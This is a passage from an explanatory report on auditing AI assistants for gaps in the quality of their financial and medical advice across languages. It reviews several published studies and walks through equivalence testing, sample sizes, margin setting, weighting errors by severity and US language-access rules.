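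False financial claims are closer to what the helpline's callers might ask about. *Same Claim, Different Judgment* (Liu, Cao and colleagues, 2026) tested 22 models on 144 claims from the fact-checking site Snopes. GPT-4.1 translated the claims into Chinese, Greek and Bengali, and native speakers checked the translations and corrected poor ones. Of the 144 claims, 121 were false, so a model that called every claim false would have had an F1 score of 0.91 on the false claims. Liu and colleagues conclude that models reliably spot false claims because every model scored above 0.85, which a model could do without telling true claims from false ones. The models did much worse at recognising the 23 true claims.

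The study mainly tested whether describing the person or market involved changed a model's verdict. Models were generally worse at recognising true claims when the description was of an ordinary investor, someone who follows the crowd, or an Asian market. The descriptions affected verdicts on false claims most in Bengali and verdicts on true claims most in Chinese, so the problem is not limited to low-resource languages. The study had only 23 true claims, so one changed verdict moves the share recognised by more than 4 percentage points. Still, the helpline's auditor should test whether the assistant rejects true information more often when a caller writes in Hindi or mentions being new to investing.

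Language may also affect how models handle risk. *Can Large Language Models Capture Human Risk Preferences?* (Song, Liu and colleagues, 2025) tested how well two OpenAI models, GPT-4o and o1-mini, predicted survey respondents' choices between gambles. One question in Hong Kong offered a guaranteed 400 or an even chance of 50 or 2,000. The prompts gave each respondent's age, sex, education, income and city. Both models predicted more cautious choices than the respondents made. For respondents in Hong Kong and Nanjing, the predictions were less accurate with Chinese prompts than with English ones, although Chinese was closer to the respondents' everyday language.

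Predicting what someone would choose is different from advising them, and both models are now old. The result gives the auditor a reason to check how much stock an AI recommends in each language, but it can't show that Chinese speakers get worse advice.

*The Indian Financial Automated Advice Bias (IFAAB) Dataset* (Mahajan, 2026) contains 31,734 replies from GPT-4o to invented clients who made the same request but differed in gender, caste, education, district and other details. Its relevance here is limited because the study did not vary the language, which Mahajan leaves to future work. GPT-4o also estimated each client's finances before and after the advice. In the simplest comparison, it estimated men's total resources to be 60 percent higher than women's before the advice and 47 percent higher afterwards.

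These figures are the model's guesses, whereas *AI Financial Advice* calculated what would follow from the advice. Most of the gap existed before the model gave any advice. When Mahajan added the client's district, the post-advice gap fell to 8 percent, which Mahajan attributes to the extra information about place. But the clients with districts were all the same age, while the others ranged from 18 to 70, and the gap was especially large at 70. Age could therefore explain much of the fall. The helpline's auditor could still use the design by sending the same client profiles in English, Hindi and Hinglish and asking the assistant what income and savings it had assumed. If it assumes that Hindi writers are poorer, that could explain any more cautious advice they get.

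The evidence closest to the helpline comes from TIFIN, an Indian financial technology company that tested its own assistant. *Multilingual Conversational AI for Financial Assistance* (Hazarika, Rajpoot and colleagues, 2025) reports that the English version completed 20 to 45 percent fewer tasks when people wrote in Hindi, Marathi, Gujarati or a mixture of languages. It often misunderstood the request, which led to errors in its answers. Even after the first repairs, the assistant had trouble with the message "mera equity exposure kitna hai?", which asks how much of the user's money is in shares.

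The company then added a step that rewrites each message in standard English before the assistant looks up any figures, and another that writes the reply in the user's language. Hazarika and colleagues report that the assistant then did as well in the other languages as in English. They measured whether it chose the right tool and had an automated judge score the replies. These measures test whether the assistant answered requests correctly more than whether its advice suited the client.

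Rewriting in English does not always help. When Ayela and Sahni used translation software to turn Greek, Chinese and Arabic exam questions into English, accuracy fell by 12 to 20 points. They attribute the drop to the loss of exact numbers and names. TIFIN used a language model to restate requests that were often short, which may be easier than translating an exam question full of figures. An operator that adds a rewriting step should have bilingual staff compare a sample of the rewritten messages with the originals, especially the amounts, interest rates and dates.

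## How much evidence shows that advice is equal

After TIFIN repaired its financial assistant, the company reported that the assistant did as well in other languages as in English. Researchers often support such claims by reporting that they found no significant difference. A significance test gives a p-value, the probability of seeing a gap at least as large as the observed one if the assistant performed equally well in the languages compared. By convention, the gap is significant if the p-value is below 0.05. A higher value can mean that performance is equal or that the test was too small to detect a gap.

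Pawel, Heyard and colleagues (2024) warn in *Replication of null results* that if a non-significant result counts as a success, researchers can almost always get one by keeping the sample small. By that standard, an operator would have a better chance of declaring an assistant's advice equal across languages if it tested only ten questions.

### Two studies that found no significant difference

Many Muslims with diabetes fast during Ramadan and need to adjust their medicines to do it safely. In *AI Chatbots as a source of Ramadan medication management advice*, Alomair, Alsuwayq and colleagues (2026) asked ChatGPT, Gemini and Copilot 23 questions about this. They asked each question in English and Arabic on two days, two weeks apart, and scored the answers against an international guideline.

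| Answer, against the guideline | English | Arabic |
|---|---|---|
| Fully consistent | 106 | 107 |
| Partly consistent | 21 | 12 |
| Harmful or contradictory | 11 | 19 |
| Total | 138 | 138 |

Harmful or contradictory answers made up 8.0 percent of the English answers and 13.8 percent of the Arabic ones. The effect of language on this accuracy scale was far from significant (p = 0.791), partly because the statistical model tested for an overall shift up or down the scale. Arabic had more answers in the worst category but also slightly more in the best, so the overall shift was small. The researchers scored safety separately, from 0 to 3. The effect of language on safety was closer to significance (p = 0.064), but the average score was slightly higher in Arabic.

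An interval for the difference in harmful answers is more informative than either p-value:

standard error = √(0.080 × 0.920 ÷ 138 + 0.138 × 0.862 ÷ 138) ≈ 0.037

95% interval = 5.8 ± 1.96 × 3.7 points ≈ −1.5 to 13 points

The results are therefore compatible with Arabic advice being slightly safer than English advice, and also with Arabic advice including 13 more harmful answers in every 100. Alomair and colleagues say the chatbots performed consistently across the two languages, but they also call the higher rate of harmful answers in Arabic clinically relevant.

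Even this interval is rough, because it treats the 138 answers in each language as independent when they came from only 23 questions. A chatbot that gets one type of insulin wrong will probably do so on both days, so repeated answers add less information than new questions would. But a hard question is likely to cause errors in both languages, which makes the comparison more precise. An interval that accounted for both effects could be wider or narrower.

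Combining the chatbots also hides differences between them, which matter because a patient usually asks only one. Harmful answers were more common in Arabic for Gemini (8 against 2) and Copilot (6 against 2), but less common for ChatGPT (5 against 7). The researchers' model allowed for some questions being harder than others and for the language gap differing between chatbots. A better analysis would also let the gap vary between questions and would treat harmful answers separately.

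Li, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Models in Patient Health Communication for Atherosclerotic Cardiovascular Disease*, asked three models 25 questions about heart disease, five times each in English and Chinese. Three cardiologists scored the replies. ChatGPT-4o's average scores were high enough to count as good on 21 of the 25 questions in each language. The researchers found no significant difference between its scores in the two languages and concluded that its performance was comparable. But with only 25 questions per language, treated as independent, the 95 percent interval for the difference in the share of good answers extends about 20 percentage points in either direction, even though the two shares are identical.

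Gemini gave good answers to 12 questions in English and 17 in Chinese. On six questions only its Chinese answers were good, and on one only its English answer was. A split at least that uneven would arise by chance about one time in eight, so it does not prove that Gemini is better in Chinese, but it is hardly evidence that the two are equal. Li and colleagues acknowledge that they did not work out in advance how many questions they needed. They also compared the languages with a test for unrelated samples, even though the questions were the same in both. They report a significant difference in how easy Gemini's answers were to understand in their results, but call it non-significant in their discussion.

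### Testing for equality directly

An *equivalence test* puts the burden of proof on whoever claims equality. The auditor first chooses a margin, the largest difference that would be too small to matter. The test then assumes that the real difference is at least that large unless the data show otherwise.

Tomek, Caldwell and Eisner (2026), in *Beyond "Non-Significant" Results*, explain the usual method, *two one-sided tests*. With a margin of 5 points, one test checks whether the data rule out a Hindi error rate at least 5 points above the English rate, and the other checks whether the data rule out a rate at least 5 points below it. The auditor can claim equivalence only if the data rule out both. If each test allows a 5 percent risk of error, this is the same as checking that the whole 90 percent interval for the difference lies between −5 and +5 points.

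The table applies this margin to the two studies, the helpline's 500 paired questions, and an invented larger test with 5,000 answers per language.

| Comparison | Extra errors outside English (points) | 90% interval | Significant difference? | Equivalent within 5 points? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ramadan, harmful answers | 5.8 | −0.3 to 11.9 | No | Not shown |
| Heart disease, ChatGPT-4o | 0 | −17 to 17 | No | Not shown |
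| Helpline, English and Hindi | 4.6 | 2.4 to 6.8 | Yes | Not shown |
| Larger test, 10 and 11.5 percent wrong | 1.5 | 0.5 to 2.5 | Yes | Yes |

In the last row, the difference is probably real but smaller than the margin. *NOLLI* (Choi, Park and colleagues, 2026) found something similar with logic puzzles in English and Korean. All 12 models passed an equivalence test with a margin of 10 points, set in advance, and the gaps ranged from 2.7 points in favour of Korean to 5.0 in favour of English. On a subset of matched puzzles, four models had significant differences that were still within the margin. The paper notes that equivalence within 10 points does not mean equal accuracy. That margin would be too wide for dangerous medical errors, because error rates of 5 and 14 percent could count as equivalent.

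If the only concern is that Hindi-speaking callers might get worse advice, the auditor can run just one of the two tests, called a *non-inferiority test*. It supports the claim "not worse than English by more than the margin". An operator that wants to say "equally good" needs both tests.

Martos, Fields and colleagues (2025), in *Accuracy of Artificial Intelligence vs Professionally Translated Discharge Instructions*, used a non-inferiority test at a children's hospital in Seattle. They scored translations from 1 to 5, and to pass, the AI's average had to be shown to be less than 0.2 points below the professionals'. The AI scored 0.08 points lower on whether Spanish translations kept the original meaning, with a confidence interval from 0.04 higher to 0.20 lower. The difference was not significant, but the AI failed the test because the interval reached the 0.2 limit. Martos and colleagues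 then call the AI inferior on meaning, but failing to prove that it is good enough does not prove that it is worse.

### How many answers a test needs

Suppose the assistant gives wrong answers to 10 percent of questions in both languages, and the auditor wants an 80 percent chance of confirming that the rates are within 5 points of each other. If all the answers are independent, the number needed in each language is

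n = (1.645 + 1.282)² × 2p(1 − p) ÷ m²

Here p is the error rate (0.10) and m is the margin (0.05). The 1.645 comes from the 5 percent risk allowed in each test, and the 1.282 comes from the 80 percent chance that both tests succeed. The formula gives about 617 answers per language, roughly twice the 300 questions in the helpline's earlier budget. A non-inferiority test needs only about 445, because 0.842 replaces 1.282.

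Auditors should check which value a published formula uses. *Certifying Compressed Language Models* (Singh, 2026) uses 0.842 for the two-sided test. With 445 answers per language, that test would have about a 60 percent chance of confirming equality, rather than 80 percent.

**Paired questions.** Asking the same questions in both languages usually reduces the number needed. The auditor replaces 2p(1 − p) with the share of questions that the assistant gets right in only one language. In the helpline example, that was 45 of the 500 questions, or 9 percent. (The other 15 discordant pairs were wrong in both languages.)

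| Margin (points) | Independent answers per language | Paired questions |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 617 | 309 |
| 3 | 1,713 | 857 |
| 2 | 3,854 | 1,927 |
| 1 | 15,415 | 7,708 |

Halving the margin quadruples the number of questions needed. The operator's original 3-point margin would therefore take 857 paired questions, even if the error rates in the two languages were exactly equal. A small real gap raises the number further. If the true error rates were 10 percent in English and 12 percent in Hindi, showing that they are within 5 points of each other would take about 1,340 independent answers per language instead of 617.

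Singh found a larger saving from pairing when comparing AI models with compressed versions of themselves, which use less memory. Across 1,707 comparisons, the paired test typically needed about a quarter as many questions as an unpaired test. The saving may be smaller between languages, because a model and its compressed copy are likely to agree more often than a model's English and Hindi answers do.

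**Repeated runs.** Asking 100 questions five times each gives 500 answers, but they are worth fewer than 500 separate questions. For an error rate in one language, the equivalent number of independent answers is

number of answers ÷ (1 + (runs − 1) × ρ)

where ρ (rho) measures how alike the answers to one question are. If ρ is 0.6, the 500 answers are worth only about 147. To calculate an interval for the gap, the auditor can repeatedly draw random samples of whole questions, keeping all the runs in both languages together. *OmnilingualGAIA2* (2026), a multilingual test of AI agents, does this with its scenarios. If an automated judge marks the answers, the interval must also allow for the judge's errors.

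**Rare severe harms.** A 5-point margin is too wide for errors that happen once in 1,000 answers, because even a fiftyfold increase would raise the rate only to 5 percent. If the auditor finds no dangerous errors in 617 Hindi answers, the true rate could still be about 1 in 200. Showing with 95 percent confidence that the rate is below 1 in 1,000 takes about 3,000 answers with no dangerous errors.

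Comparing languages is even harder. If the rate is 1 in 1,000 in both languages, ruling out that the rate in Hindi is twice as high would take more than 12,000 independent answers in each language. It is more practical to test the riskiest subjects separately, such as drug combinations and emergency symptoms, and set a maximum rate for each language. The results would describe only those subjects and could not be applied to the average call.

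An operator that claims its assistant gives equally good advice in ten languages has to pass ten tests, one for each language. Even if the claim is true, an 80 percent chance of passing each test gives only an 11 percent chance of passing all ten, assuming the results are independent. Raising the chance of passing all ten to 80 percent would take about 1,100 answers per language.

If the operator instead advertises whichever of the ten languages pass, it has ten chances to make a false claim. *PRISM* (2026), a study of AI models that use software tools, handles this by dividing the permitted 5 percent risk equally among its five equivalence claims. Dividing it among ten languages would allow each test a 0.5 percent risk and require about 1,070 answers per language instead of 617.

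### Who should set the margin

The operator should not set the margin alone, because a wider margin makes it easier to claim that the advice is equal. Doctors can say how each kind of error could harm a patient, and financial advisers can estimate how much bad advice would cost. People who use the service in each language should help decide how much extra risk is acceptable. Stating the margin as a number of people makes it easier to judge. If 20,000 Hindi-speaking callers a month ask about medicines, a 5-percentage-point margin allows up to 1,000 more of them to get a wrong answer than if they had asked in English.

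Researchers often base margins on the scores instead. *The Blindness of Document-Level Translation Evaluation* (2026) treats 3 points on a 100-point scale as negligible, partly because this is about a fifth of the standard deviation, a measure of how much the scores vary. That may be reasonable for comparing translations, but the spread of scores doesn't show how many patients an error would hurt. Martos and colleagues had a better basis for their 0.2-point margin, which they chose with the hospital's language-services staff as a clinically meaningful difference. But experts can reasonably choose different limits. *Evaluating LingualAI*, which compared an AI system with human interpreters, allowed 0.3 points on a 5-point scale, so a difference of 0.25 could pass in that study but fail in Martos and colleagues' Seattle study.

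*Does Summary Evaluation Survive Translation to Other Languages?* (2021) found that small changes in the margin could greatly change how many comparisons counted as equivalent. The auditor should therefore publish the margin and the reasons for it before seeing any answers. Singh checked 16 published claims that compressed models were as good as the originals, and none had stated a numerical margin in advance. *PRISM* adopted a 7-point margin at a reviewer's suggestion after its main results were known, and rightly calls that analysis exploratory.

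If nobody agreed on a margin beforehand, the auditor can report the narrowest one the data support, as *Open-Weight Masked Introspection* (2026) does, and let readers decide whether it is narrow enough. For harmful answers in the Ramadan study, that margin is about 12 points.

*A Framework for Auditing Chatbots for Dialect-Based Quality-of-Service Harms* (2025) suggests that auditors apply a company's quality threshold equally to every dialect. If the company hasn't published one, the paper suggests testing for significant differences. Such a test can reveal a problem but can't show equality, so the auditor would still have to propose a margin.

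### Giving severe errors more weight

Counting every error equally would treat a wrong approval date like a wrong dose. Martos and colleagues used five levels of severity, from errors that harm the patient to those with no effect on care. One of the worst translations left out an instruction to take rescue medication. An auditor could give each level a weight and add up the results, but the weights can hide the errors that matter most, as in these invented figures.

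| Errors per 1,000 answers | English | Hindi |
|---|---|---|
| Could injure the caller | 2 | 8 |
| Could delay care | 20 | 20 |
| Minor | 80 | 20 |
| Total | 102 | 48 |
| Total with weights of 10, 3 and 1 | 160 | 160 |
| Total with weights of 100, 3 and 1 | 340 | 880 |

Dangerous errors are four times as common in Hindi, but a plain count of all errors makes Hindi look better, and the lighter weights make the languages look equal. The auditor should set a separate limit for dangerous errors that good performance elsewhere cannot offset. A weighted total is more useful for the remaining errors, provided the auditor also publishes the separate counts.

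### When people ask different questions

Real callers don't ask the same questions in every language, so a difference in scores may come from the subjects they ask about. For example, English-speaking callers might mostly ask the helpline about medicines, while Hindi-speaking callers mostly ask about savings. If the assistant handles savings less well in both languages, the Hindi scores will be lower even if its advice on each subject is equally good in both.

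| | English: share of questions (%) | English: acceptable answers (%) | Hindi: share of questions (%) | Hindi: acceptable answers (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Medicines | 70 | 95 | 30 | 93 |
| Savings | 30 | 80 | 70 | 78 |
| All questions | 100 | 90.5 | 100 | 82.5 |

The overall gap is 8 points, but the gap within each subject is only 2. To adjust for this, the auditor applies the same mix of subjects to both languages. If half the questions were on each subject, the scores would be 87.5 percent in English and 85.5 percent in Hindi.

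Both comparisons are worth publishing. The 2-point gap suggests that the Hindi itself is a minor problem. The unadjusted 82.5 percent is what Hindi-speaking callers experience, and is the figure to compare with a minimum standard. The operator would help these callers most by improving the advice on savings.

The adjustment works only for differences that the auditor has recorded, and only if both groups ask some questions on each subject. Hindi questions about medicines might still involve more complicated illnesses than English questions do. Experts can rate each question's difficulty and risk without seeing the answer, and the auditor can then compare questions with similar ratings. The auditor shouldn't adjust for whether the assistant understood the message, because misunderstanding Hindi is one way it can fail Hindi-speaking callers. A separate set of matched questions is the best check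 on what the adjustment misses.

### What US health rules require

US health regulations rely on human review instead of a statistical comparison. *Meaningful access for individuals with limited English proficiency* (eCFR, the government's online code of regulations, as of July 20, 2026) requires the health organisations it covers to provide free language assistance that is "accurate and timely". A qualified human translator must review a machine translation if the text is critical to a person's rights, benefits or access to care, if accuracy is essential, or if the source contains complex, non-literal or technical language.

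The section sets no error rate, sample size or margin. Officials judging whether an organisation has provided meaningful access must give substantial weight to the nature and importance of the health programme and the communication. An assistant could therefore pass an equivalence test and still need human review of its translations.

The rule applies less clearly to a chatbot that writes its advice directly in Spanish instead of translating an English text. Nguyen (2026) says in *AI In Healthcare Translation And Interpretive Services* that the federal framework neither clearly includes nor excludes AI. Nguyen also describes a December 2024 letter in which the US Department of Health and Human Services (HHS) allowed human review to wait until after an emergency, provided it happened as soon as practicable.

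A measured language gap may now matter less under a separate law, Title VI of the Civil Rights Act, which bans discrimination by race, colour or national origin in federally funded programmes. In July 2026, HHS (2026) announced a rule ending liability for "disparate impact" under its Title VI regulations. According to LeadingAge's *HHS Eliminates Disparate Impact Provisions from Title VI Regulations*, the old regulations covered conduct with a discriminatory effect as well as a discriminatory purpose. Evidence that a chatbot gives worse advice in Spanish would show an effect, but would not by itself show that anyone intended it.
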